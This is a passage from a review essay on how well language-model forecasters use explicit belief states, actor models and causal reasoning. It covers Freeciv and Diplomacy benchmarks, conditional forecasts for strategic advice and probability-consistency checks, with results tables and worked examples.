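An explicit model also needs suitable inputs. Zhang, Abbood and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting*, varied what the forecaster could read. Given two countries and a date, such as Australia and China on 3 November 2023, the forecaster predicts which types of event from a standard list of codes will occur between them. The F1 score combines the share of predicted types that occurred with the share of occurring types that the forecaster predicted, and 100 is perfect.

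| Information supplied (forecast one day ahead) | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| How often each type of event had occurred | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| A list of past events | 41.2 | 46.7 |
| News headlines only | 14.1 | 14.5 |

The models did far better with records of past events than with news text, and between 60% and 80% of their predictions of the top event type matched the most frequent type in the records. These results are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they look, because the task favours counting. The records contain the codes that the model has to return, whereas with a headline about a trade dispute the model has to work out which code applies. Zhang and colleagues also found that the larger models could make some use of headlines alongside the statistics, while smaller ones struggled with the extra text.

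The same study tested whether the models' own written thoughts helped. The researchers collected everything a model had retrieved during its research and had it answer from that material, with or without the thoughts it had written along the way. They then gave the smaller models the material and thoughts of Llama 3 70B instead. These are GPT-4o mini's scores, averaged over forecasts from one to 90 days ahead:

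| Source of the material and thoughts | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini itself | 39.8 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.9 | 40.2 |

GPT-4o mini's forecasts got worse when it used its own reasoning and slightly better when it used the larger model's. Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts got worse with either, but less so with the larger model's. Mistral 7B did not show this pattern. With only 100 questions, differences of one or two points may be due to chance, but the results suggest that the benefit of explicit reasoning depends on its quality.

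### Keeping a written belief state

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports the clearest gain from an explicit structure. Its system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, updates a short record called a belief state after every search. The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions.

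In one example, the forecaster estimated in five separate runs the probability that the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the estimate fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 65% after the forecaster found President Trump's order and Google's change of label. It ended at 28% because WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that someone has to redraw. The other four runs left out this constraint on the people who decide what the site shows. The average forecast was 57%, and the name did not appear in time.

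Murphy removed one component at a time and measured the change in the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The base system used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions, without market prices.

| System | Prediction-market questions | Data-series questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1 | 61.8 | 69.4 |
| No belief state | 74.6 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
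| No search | 68.7 | 61.1 | 64.9 |

Removing the belief state reduced performance by 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 for removing search. On the market questions, the loss corresponds to a rise in the Brier score from about 0.052 to 0.065. In Murphy's later tests, the belief state produced a gain of 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash but no gain for GPT-5.4.

The belief state probably doesn't work by improving the forecaster's model of actors. It helped more on data series, such as share prices and temperatures, than on market questions, which more often concern people's decisions. A simpler explanation is that a short record keeps the important facts from getting lost in a long series of search results.

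Murphy also tried to replace the model's own revisions with a formula. For each search result, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen (*r*₁) and if it were not (*r*₀). The formula then added up the evidence in log odds:

final log odds = initial log odds + α Σ ln[(*r*₁ + 0.5)/(*r*₀ + 0.5)].

The factor α reduces the weight of each result because several articles often repeat the same fact. With α = 0.35, ratings of 8 and 4 would move a forecast from 50% to about 56%. On 80 questions with identical evidence, the best version of the formula reached an index of 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own revisions, even though Murphy chose the formula's α on the same questions. The ratings came from the smaller Gemini Flash, so a better rater might narrow the gap.

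### A simulated society and two favourable results

Unlike these systems, a social simulation represents individual people, at least in principle. Wang and colleagues tested one called MiroFish, which simulates a population of agents that react to events. They used SocietyBench, their set of five disguised events, and also tested two other agent frameworks. LangGraph makes a plan before answering, and AutoGen has several agents debate. All three frameworks ran on the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

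| System | Probability score | Date score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao alone | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| LangGraph | 62.0 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| AutoGen | 58.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| MiroFish | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.1 |

None of them improved on the base model overall. On the probability score, MiroFish beat the base model by 0.7 points for the Wuhan library dispute and trailed it by 0.8 for the US-Iran conflict. Each system answered once per language edition, so differences this small could be noise. AutoGen's larger loss is also hard to interpret, because the probability score rewards overconfidence and a debate may make forecasts more moderate. Doubao was among the weakest of the six models on SocietyBench, and a simulated population can only be as realistic as the model used to simulate its members.

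Two recent studies report gains from explicit causal models. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro keep a record of the factors behind an outcome and revise it as news arrived. On 24 questions from the news replay by Goel and colleagues, its accuracy before the events resolved was 28.6%, compared with 21.3% for a baseline agent using the same model, a gap equivalent to fewer than two questions. CauProphet also had tools for causal analysis and for comparing rival explanations, so the causal record was not the only difference between the two agents.

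*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula instead. GPT-4o mini extracts causal links from the evidence, labels each as causing, enabling or preventing something, and rates its strength. The program multiplies the strengths along each chain of links and discards chains that largely repeat one another. It then combines the chains that support the same answer, so two chains with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70. Last, it weighs the two answers against each other and blends the result with the language model's own estimate. Liu and colleagues report better calibration, Brier scores and accuracy than 13 other methods on three older models. The gain may come largely from not counting the same fact twice, which would help whether or not the evidence concerns an actor.

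Such structures can be useful even when accuracy stays the same. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a scaffold that calculates a base probability from an explicit model and then adjusts it for factors specific to the case. The forecast follows from these steps, so a reader can find the one that went wrong, which is rarely possible with an ordinary written explanation.

### Three explanations for the missing gain

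One explanation is that language models already model the actors silently, so writing out an explicit model adds nothing. This fits the finding by Sarfati and colleagues that forced answers usually matched reasoned ones, and it might also explain why GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a belief state. But a forecaster that relies on base rates would also show no change if what it wrote didn't affect its final forecast. If Opus 4.6 was silently modelling the Nigerian union and the Brazilian legislators, it modelled them badly.

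The explicit models the forecaster builds may also be poor. A forecaster that misreads a government's aims will do worse if it relies on its own analysis. This explanation has the most direct support, from the low key-event recall in WorldReasoner and from GPT-4o mini's improvement when given a larger model's thoughts. However, the experiment that supplied those thoughts involved only small, old models.

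Alternatively, an actor model may not help answer these questions. It clearly doesn't help predict airport temperatures, and only 88 of WorldReasoner's 345 questions concern politics. This explanation is less convincing for SocietyBench, where all five events depend on people's decisions. But almost half of its probability questions are about whether the same event will happen within periods of different lengths, which tests timing more than motives.

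To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs questions for which past frequencies and the actors' incentives suggest opposite answers. The same forecaster would answer each question with no actor model, with one it writes itself, and with one that experts write before the outcome is known. The experts would describe the actors' aims, beliefs and constraints but give no forecast. As a control, the forecaster would also answer with a text of equal length that describes the background without mentioning anyone's aims.

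| Explanation | No written actor model | The forecaster's own | The experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already models the actors silently | Accurate | Little change | Little change |
| Its explicit models are poor | Inaccurate | Little change, or worse | Better |
| Earlier questions did not reward actor models | Inaccurate | Better | Better |

If the forecaster is inaccurate in all three conditions, it probably cannot turn even a good actor model into a probability. Chi and colleagues suspect that forecasters have the same problem with causal graphs. The evaluator should also reverse one actor's aim in the written model. If the forecast does not change, the forecaster wrote or read the model without using it.

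The experts' model is the hardest part to supply because nobody knows for certain what a real government wants. CivWorldBench also tests structured reasoning, but it avoids this problem by using a simulated world where the actors' traits are known.

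## Testing in simulated worlds where the actors' traits are known

In a computer strategy game, an evaluator can check a forecaster's beliefs about a leader's aims and rerun events under a different policy, neither of which is possible in the real world. The program stores each player's traits as numbers, and researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on from the same moment.

Two benchmarks use Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilizations build cities, research technologies, trade, form alliances and fight over hundreds of turns. The computer controls every civilization, and the language model only observes and forecasts.

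### ForecastBench-Sim and its paired worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave language models a fixed written report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. One report describes five civilizations. The largest, Komi, has 19 cities and 261 gold, while two others are in anarchy. Tables show each civilization's treasury, population and territory over time, and a list of events covers changes of government, new technologies and new cities. One question is whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers generate the games themselves, so the outcomes cannot be in a model's training data.

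The benchmark has 11 such worlds, with 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, set 30 to 210 turns ahead. On the yes-or-no questions, nine models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.220 (GPT-5.1) and 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged 0.205 at 30 turns ahead but 0.287 at 150 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%. They answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had not misread the reports.

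People also found the game hard. Ten members of the general public answered 24 questions about quantities by assigning probabilities to five ranges. Their combined forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from assigning each range equal probability. The group was too small and too new to the game to serve as a human baseline.

To test conditional forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game at turn 60, changed one thing and let the game continue. In one test a civilization became a republic, and in the other it received 500 gold. Each model made one forecast without knowing about the change and another after reading about it. For all nine models, the second forecast was on average closer to what happened in the changed world. The gains were small (0.029–0.057 for the republic and 0.013–0.062 for the gold), and some of the gain in the gold test may come from simply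 adding 500 to the treasury, which requires no reasoning about what the ruler wants.

A check on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine, is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, but it rose to 0.360 with the condition about the republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts became much worse, so the response doesn't show that it understood the change's effects.

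### When growth stops

The same team found direct signs of extrapolation in the game. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models' forecasts of quantities. For each quantity, a model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Models with higher general capability were more accurate at 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42).

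The more capable models raised their highest forecast value in line with past growth, but that growth often stopped. In 91% of worlds, for example, treasuries ended more than 40% below their peak. This problem didn't show up in the yes-or-no questions, where more capable models did better (0.45), because a forecast that a treasury will pass 1,000 gold is equally wrong whether the model expected 1,100 or 50,000.

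Merrill and colleagues reproduced the pattern with simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them (−0.62), but not with steady linear growth (0.61). It also appeared in real data, including Brazilian prices from the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that currency reform might stabilize prices, then added "But following the trend" and gave central forecasts about seven million times too high. The forecasts hardly reflected the possibility of reform, even though the government had strong reasons to pursue it. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum in the tests on real data, but in the game the pattern was stronger (−0.56) among models that used their normal reasoning.

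### How CivWorldBench works

In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask models what the civilizations want, a question missing from the other two studies. They use 475 Freeciv worlds with three to ten civilizations each. Models make forecasts at four decision points the researchers chose in each world, 1,900 in all.

Each civilization has four traits (aggression, expansion, trade and building), usually on a scale from 10 to 150, which the program uses in its formulas. For example, every civilization has a hidden attitude toward each of the others, between −1,000 and 1,000, and declares war on its chosen target when that attitude falls below a threshold. The threshold is about −360 for an aggression of 10 and −15 for an aggression of 150, so an aggressive civilization needs much less hostility to start a war. It also refuses any ceasefire for the first 30 to 60 turns, while the least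 aggressive kind refuses for two to four.

At each decision point, the model reads three reports on the game, usually 40 turns apart, and a summary of the events between them. It then answers questions at three levels:

- **Forecasting:** estimate eleven quantities, such as gold, cities and military units, and the probability of events such as the capture of a city.
- **Inference:** rank the civilizations on each trait, and work out three hidden rules of the world, such as how often disasters strike.
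- **Intervention:** predict the effect of one of eleven kinds of edit, such as destroying cities, granting a technology or raising a civilization's aggression.

The main setting gives the model the whole map in 225 of the worlds. A second setting gives it only one civilization's view of the same worlds, and a third uses the other 250 worlds, which vary the rules, map sizes and difficulty. A separate experiment tests the value of the models' advice to a player.

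For the intervention questions, the researchers continue each saved game in four ways:

1. The *control* run continues without any change.
2. The *repeat* run does the same again, to check that the saved game replays consistently.
3. The *real-edit* run makes a substantial change, such as adding 90 to a civilization's aggression.
4. The *placebo* run makes a negligible change of the same kind, such as adding 3.

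The true effect is the difference between the real-edit run and the control run. The predicted effect is the difference between the model's forecasts with and without the edit. A model can therefore be wrong about the size of a treasury but right about how much an edit will change it.

Even a negligible edit can change the order in which the game uses its random numbers, and two runs may then diverge by chance. Placebo and control runs were identical on 56% of the measured values. Their differences on the rest show how much of an apparent effect could be due to chance.

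### Scoring a predicted effect

The main measure of success is *Capture*, which is roughly the share of the real effect that the model predicts. For a set of cases with true effects *d* and predicted effects *d̂*,

Capture = 1 − Σ|*d̂* − *d*| / Σ|*d*|.

If the true effect is 1 unit, the scores are as follows:

- Predicting 1.2 gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Predicting no effect gives 1 − 1 = 0.
- Predicting 3 gives 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest score possible.

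A model that gets the direction right but predicts more than twice the real effect therefore scores worse than one that predicts no effect. Li and colleagues calculate Capture for each kind of edit and average the results.

Two other measures accompany it. *Direction* is how often the predicted change has the right sign. *Specificity* compares how far forecasts move under placebos and under real edits:

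specificity = 1 − (average shift under placebos / average shift under real edits).

A forecaster that reacts only to real edits scores 1, and one that reacts equally to both scores 0.

### Results on the three levels

The table shows the results in the main setting. The first column gives the reduction in error compared with extending the trend between the last two reports. The second gives the improvement in the Brier score over a simple reference, usually a base rate supplied in the prompt. For traits, the figure is the share of pairs of civilizations that the model ranked correctly. Guessing gives 50% for both traits and direction.

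| Forecaster | Quantities | Events | Traits | Direction | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.021 | 54% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.023 | 50% | 57% | −0.25 |
| Inkling | 0.22 | 0.012 | 53% | 54% | −0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 0.007 | 52% | 61% | −0.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.025 | 50% | 61% | −0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.26 | 0.011 | 52% | 60% | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.19 | 0.017 | 53% | 64% | −0.58 |
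| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.022 | 56% | 63% | −0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 | 0.012 | 52% | 64% | −0.61 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.08 | 0.003 | 52% | 43% | −0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | −0.031 | 50% | 57% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.021 | 56% | 76% | 0.13 |
| Estimated limit | 0.68 | 0.108 | 59% | 71% | 0.39 |

All eleven models beat the trend line, the best by more than a third, so they do more than extend a straight line. They improved much less on the base rates. The largest improvement was 0.025, when about 0.108 was possible, and gpt-oss-120b did worse than the base rates in its prompt.

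The two best forecasters of quantities and events, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, ranked the traits no better than chance, so they evidently did not need to know which civilization was aggressive to forecast well. But the traits are hard to detect. The researchers trained a statistical model on 33 detailed measures of each civilization's behaviour, which the language models did not have, and it ranked only 59% of pairs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 56% correctly, two thirds of the way from chance to that figure. The test therefore cannot distinguish well between a model that ignores character and one that looks for it and finds too little evidence. Because the true traits are on record, researchers could also train probes on the open models to see whether their activations contain more information about a trait than their answers do.

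Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave unreadable answers to a third or more of these questions, and those answers counted as wrong. When it gave a readable prediction of a change, the sign was right 64% of the time. Scores for direction were also closer to their limit than the other scores were to theirs, because some real effects are too small to separate from chance. The system with the manual exceeded the estimated limit of 71%, partly because the measure leaves out cases where a forecaster predicts no change, and this system predicted no change in a third of cases.

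The models were poor at predicting the size of the effects. Nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 on Capture, and a forecaster that never predicted any effect would have beaten all eleven. Among predictions with the right direction, 17% to 35%, depending on the model, were more than twice the real effect, while others were less than half of it. Scaling all the predictions down would therefore not solve the problem.

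Li and colleagues combine all levels and settings into one index, on which the estimated ceiling scores 100%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the eleven models, at 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% alone and 51% with the manual and tools. GPT-6 Astra, which they added later and tested on only 60 decision points, scored 37%. These percentages don't measure how much of anything a forecaster understands. For example, the scale for Capture runs from −1 to an estimated ceiling of 0.39, so a forecaster that predicts no effect gets (0 + 1)/(0.39 + 1) = 72% for that part of the index, compared with 66% for Opus 5.

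### Over-reaction or noise

Most models' forecasts moved about as much under placebos as under real edits. The average shift, in units of each quantity's normal variation, was 0.17 in both cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.20 in both for Qwen3.8-27B. Opus 5's forecasts moved less, by 0.07 under real edits and 0.06 under placebos. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to edits.

Random variation between runs is another possible explanation, because the predicted effect is the difference between two separate answers. The researchers ran the open models at a setting that makes their answers vary, and they did not measure how much the answers differ between identical runs. Suppose an edit with a true effect of 1 has no influence on a model's forecast, but the forecast moves by 1.5 at random, up or down with equal probability. The error is then 0.5 or 2.5, which averages 1.5 and gives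 a Capture of −0.5. The forecast would also shift just as much under placebos. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since such a model would get the direction right only half the time, but it could account for much of the negative Capture.

The system with the manual fits this explanation. It answered the questions with and without the edit in one session and kept notes so that its answers agreed. Its forecasts barely moved under either real edits or placebos, but they moved about seven times as much under real edits.

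Models can predict the size of some real effects well when the question asks for the effect directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had published before running their studies, most of which were randomized experiments. Vivalt then compared the forecasts with results released after the models were trained. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Its forecasts were close to the right scale, with a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

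So the poor Capture scores need not carry over to real policies. But the economists' experiments are easier to predict in some ways, because they measure averages over many people instead of one ruler's decision. A model may also know from earlier experiments how large such effects usually are, so it could predict a small effect for a training programme without modelling any particular person.

### Adding knowledge and structure

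The system with the manual resembles the experiment proposed earlier, in which experts write the actor model for the forecaster. The manual explains the game's rules, how the computer players decide, and which behaviour indicates which trait. It also includes patterns from 447 other games, but no answers for the worlds in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 70% of the hidden rules with the manual and 50% without it, and its Capture rose from −0.60 to 0.13.

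However, its ranking of traits stayed at 56%, so the improvement on interventions did not come from judging the civilizations' characters better. It may have come from knowledge of how the game works, the chance to calculate, or more consistent answers, all of which the researchers changed at once.

Li and colleagues gave three smaller models a short note on how each kind of edit works, for example that a more aggressive civilization declares war sooner. This information alone did little to help. In the main setting, Capture rose by 0.10 for Qwen3.8-27B but fell by 0.10 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and by 0.07 for Gemma 4 31B. Each comparison covers only about 50 cases, so these changes may be due to chance.

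The researchers also tested whether structured reasoning helps. In the *Table* condition, the model predicts the state of the game at several points along the way before it gives its final answer. In the *Code* condition, it writes a small simulator, which the researchers run 50 times. These are the Capture scores, averaged over the main setting and the worlds with varied rules:

| Model | Free reasoning | Table | Code |
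|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.61 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.56 |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five on the overall index, clearly improved. Writing code made the other four worse, and the tables made little difference to them. This fits the explanation that explicit models help only when they are good enough. But Sol answered at only 30 decision points, compared with 190 for the others, and it still did worse than predicting no effect. Its simulators also made its ordinary forecasts less accurate.

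The intermediate predictions show, as real forecasts cannot, when a final answer came out well despite a wrong account of how events would unfold. Depending on the model, in 5–10% of cases the final answer beat the trend line although the predictions for the steps before it did not.

### Programmed players and real people

The civilizations are programs, so a forecaster could score well by learning their formulas, which would not show that it can model a human leader. For example, the rule for declaring war does not account for someone who threatens an action to gain a concession, like the leader of the Nigerian lecturers' union.

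The researchers also changed the game's program in five places to make the traits matter and allow ceasefires, because in the standard version several traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended. A model that learned about Freeciv from its training data may therefore expect the wrong behaviour, and only the system with the manual had a description of the changes. Some of the low scores may reflect unfamiliar rules rather than poor reasoning about actors.

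In reply, Li and colleagues point out that models with a higher index also do better on real forecasting leaderboards. The correlations range from 0.79 to 0.95 across ForecastBench, the Metaculus leaderboard and Prophet Arena. The correlation is 0.73 when the leaderboards are combined, and chance alone would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time.

Each comparison, however, covers only four to six models, and more capable models tend to do better at everything. On the same models, an index of general capability predicted the leaderboards better than Li and colleagues' index in three of four comparisons, for example with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.95 on the Metaculus leaderboard. The fourth comparison had only three models. Li and colleagues stress that their index correlates more strongly with the leaderboards than with general capability (0.76), but this does not show which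 index predicts the leaderboards better. Lee and colleagues tested 30 models on ForecastBench-Sim and found a rank correlation of only 0.43 with ForecastBench.

Even a perfect correlation between the CivWorldBench index and the leaderboards would not settle whether language model forecasters reason about actors. The index combines ordinary forecasting with traits and interventions, so the correlation does not show that traits and interventions matter for real forecasts. A forecaster can also rank high on a leaderboard without a model of the actors.

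Records of games between people answer the objection more directly. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around Europe. All players write their orders in secret, and the rules then determine the next position. This separates the actors from the mechanics:

P(next board | own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | own orders) × P(next board | all orders),

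where the sum runs over everything the other players might do, and every probability also depends on the game so far. Only the first factor on the right requires a model of the other players.

When GPT-6-Sol received everyone's orders, it predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5% of the time. When it received only one player's orders and had to anticipate the rest, its accuracy was 7.5%, slightly below the 7.7% achieved by assuming that the other players do nothing. In the phases where units move and fight, no model beat that assumption, including two smaller ones that Ni and colleagues had trained on such games. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

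A forecast of the whole board counts as wrong if a single unit is misplaced, and nobody knows how often even an excellent judge of the players could guess all their secret orders. But scoring each unit separately gives almost the same result: GPT-6-Sol scores 83.3 out of 100, and assuming that the other players do nothing scores 83.0. The players in these games could not negotiate, so the test leaves out promises and threats, which a forecaster of real governments would also have to interpret.

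## Deciding how far to trust strategic advice

An ordinary forecast gives the chance that a rival will carry out a threat. Advice on whether to give in needs two forecasts, one for what the rival will do after a concession and one for what it will do after a refusal. These are *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event or action occurs. Most evidence on the accuracy of AI forecasters comes from ordinary questions, so decision-makers can learn little from it about how accurate conditional forecasts are.

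### Equal accuracy, opposite advice

In an invented example, a rival has carried out two of its last ten threats and now makes another. Two forecasters with equally good records both put the risk at 20%. If the rival carries out the threat, the harm is 100. A concession costs 10, whatever the rival does next. The expected costs are therefore

refusing: 100 × risk after a refusal
conceding: 10 + 100 × risk after a concession,

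and conceding pays only if it lowers the risk by more than ten percentage points.

One forecaster extrapolates from a tally of past threats. The tally doesn't record concessions, so this forecaster puts the risk at 20% whether or not a concession is made. The other forecaster models the rival's leaders as mainly wanting something to show people at home, and so expects a concession to cut the risk to 5%.

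| | Risk after refusing | Risk after conceding | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolator's forecast | 20% | 20% | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| Actor modeller's forecast | 20% | 5% | 20 | 15 | Concede |
| If conceding emboldens the rival | 20% | 25% | 20 | 35 | Refuse |

In the last row, the actor model is wrong. A client who concedes on the actor modeller's advice pays 35, but would have paid 20 on the extrapolator's advice.

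Past scores cannot show which forecaster to follow. As long as the client refuses to concede, both forecasters predict 20% and earn the same Brier score, and nobody learns what effect a concession would have had.

The forecast can also change the decision and so the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads governments to prevent them. Suppose the actor modeller is right and the client concedes whenever the published risk is 20%. The true risk is then 5%. But if the forecaster publishes 5%, the client sees little danger and refuses, which raises the risk to 20% again. Neither number can be correct once published. Two conditional forecasts, 20% if the client refuses and 5% if it concedes, remain correct whatever the client decides.

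### Observing and intervening

Advice about whether to concede requires P(attack | do(concede)), the probability of an attack if someone steps in and makes the target concede. A conditional forecast can instead give P(attack | concede), the probability of an attack in cases where one learns that the target conceded. The notation follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between making something happen and observing that it has happened.

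The two differ when something else affects both the choice and the outcome. Suppose records cover 100 threats, and governments mostly conceded when the rival had already moved its troops.

| | Carried out after a concession | Carried out after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Troops had moved (40 threats) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Troops had not moved (60 threats) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
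| All threats | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

Overall, attacks were slightly more common after concessions. But within each row concessions went with fewer attacks, and the totals mislead because governments conceded to the more serious threats. If troop movements are the only such common cause, the effect of a choice is the average over the rows, weighted by how common each situation is:

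P(attack | do(concede)) = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 0% = 12%
P(attack | do(refuse)) = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

A forecaster that has learned the pattern in the totals would advise against conceding, although conceding cuts the risk by 18 points.

The economist Robert Lucas gave a further reason for caution in 1976. People adapt their behaviour to the policy they face, so a regularity that held under one policy may disappear under another. His best-known example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If a government accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices. Lucas also argued that the features that make an economic model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its ability to evaluate a policy.

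His argument applies to the concession too. Even if the actor modeller is right about this one threat, a rival that learns threats work may make more of them. A policy of conceding loses 15 per threat and a policy of refusing loses 20, so conceding loses more overall if it raises the number of threats by more than a third. An adviser therefore has to model how the rival will respond to the policy as well as to the single act.

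### How far conditional forecasting has come

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats conditional forecasts as unfinished work. About a year before it was written, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems were better or worse than an average smart person, but they thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. A new benchmark was some months away.

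Alexander uses an example to distinguish conditional from causal forecasts. If the Democrats win an election, the economy may be more likely to do badly the next year, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. The experts suggested that an AI could forecast many combinations of circumstances and then compare cases that differ only in who won. This is the same weighting as in the table of threats, with more rows. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a machine could forecast but people could not. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

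The method has limits that more computing cannot remove. It fails if the forecaster leaves out a common cause, such as a secret message that prompted both the concession and the attack. It also fails if the forecaster holds fixed something the action changes. For example, comparing only cases in which the rival's leaders stayed equally angry would hide any benefit a concession brings by calming them.

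Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts both branches together so that they don't diverge as two separate runs would. This should reduce noise in the difference between them. One example forecasts when a service will be restored under each of three assumed causes of the failure. A user might learn the cause but would not choose it, so a user who wants advice about an action should state in the question that the condition is a deliberate choice.

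The most encouraging evidence comes from Vivalt's study of economic interventions. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were more accurate than predicting no effect. They were also more accurate than predicting the average effect found in the other papers, which had a mean squared error over 60% higher than the model's. About 80% of results fell within the models' 80% ranges, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Forecasts also tended to be more accurate when the study plan was longer, so it may help to describe an option in detail before asking a model about it. But these interventions did not involve an opponent trying to outwit the researchers.

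### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Forecasts for related questions should obey the rules of probability. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, it has made a mistake. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second chance can't be higher than the first. Anyone can check this before the election.

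The check matters for advice because inconsistent forecasts can support either option. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. One model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges of a share's return, but 81.7% to the two ranges combined, instead of their sum, 78.3%. Across 15 models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise inconsistency tenfold.

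But a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% breaks no rule of probability.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to improve consistency and accuracy together. For each ForecastBench question, they had a model write the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader and narrower versions. GPT-5.1 forecast each separately, with search. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and their written reasoning and revise the forecasts.

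| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among opposites and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

Negative numbers are improvements. The untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. Yuan and colleagues use the election example to explain how this can happen. The smallest consistent adjustment moves both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the adjustment made it less accurate. The written reasoning helps the model decide which forecast to move, and without it the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

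Training for accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a small model became more consistent on most checks after such training, but the inconsistency between its forecasts for a question and for the opposite question grew by 46%.

None of Yuan and colleagues' three types of rule covers conditional forecasts. One rule for such forecasts is that the overall risk must lie between the risks in the two branches. If those risks are 5% and 20%, the overall risk cannot be 30%. The rule holds when the branches are conditions that one learns about, but not always when they are deliberate choices. For example, a government that concedes only when conceding will work faces a lower overall risk than if it always conceded or always refused.

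Both forecasters in the concession example pass this check. If the client has a 10% chance of conceding, the extrapolator's overall risk estimate is 20% and the actor modeller's is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%. The forecast that conceding raises the risk to 25% would also pass. Failing the check is therefore a reason to distrust the advice, but the check can't be used to tell which actor model is right.

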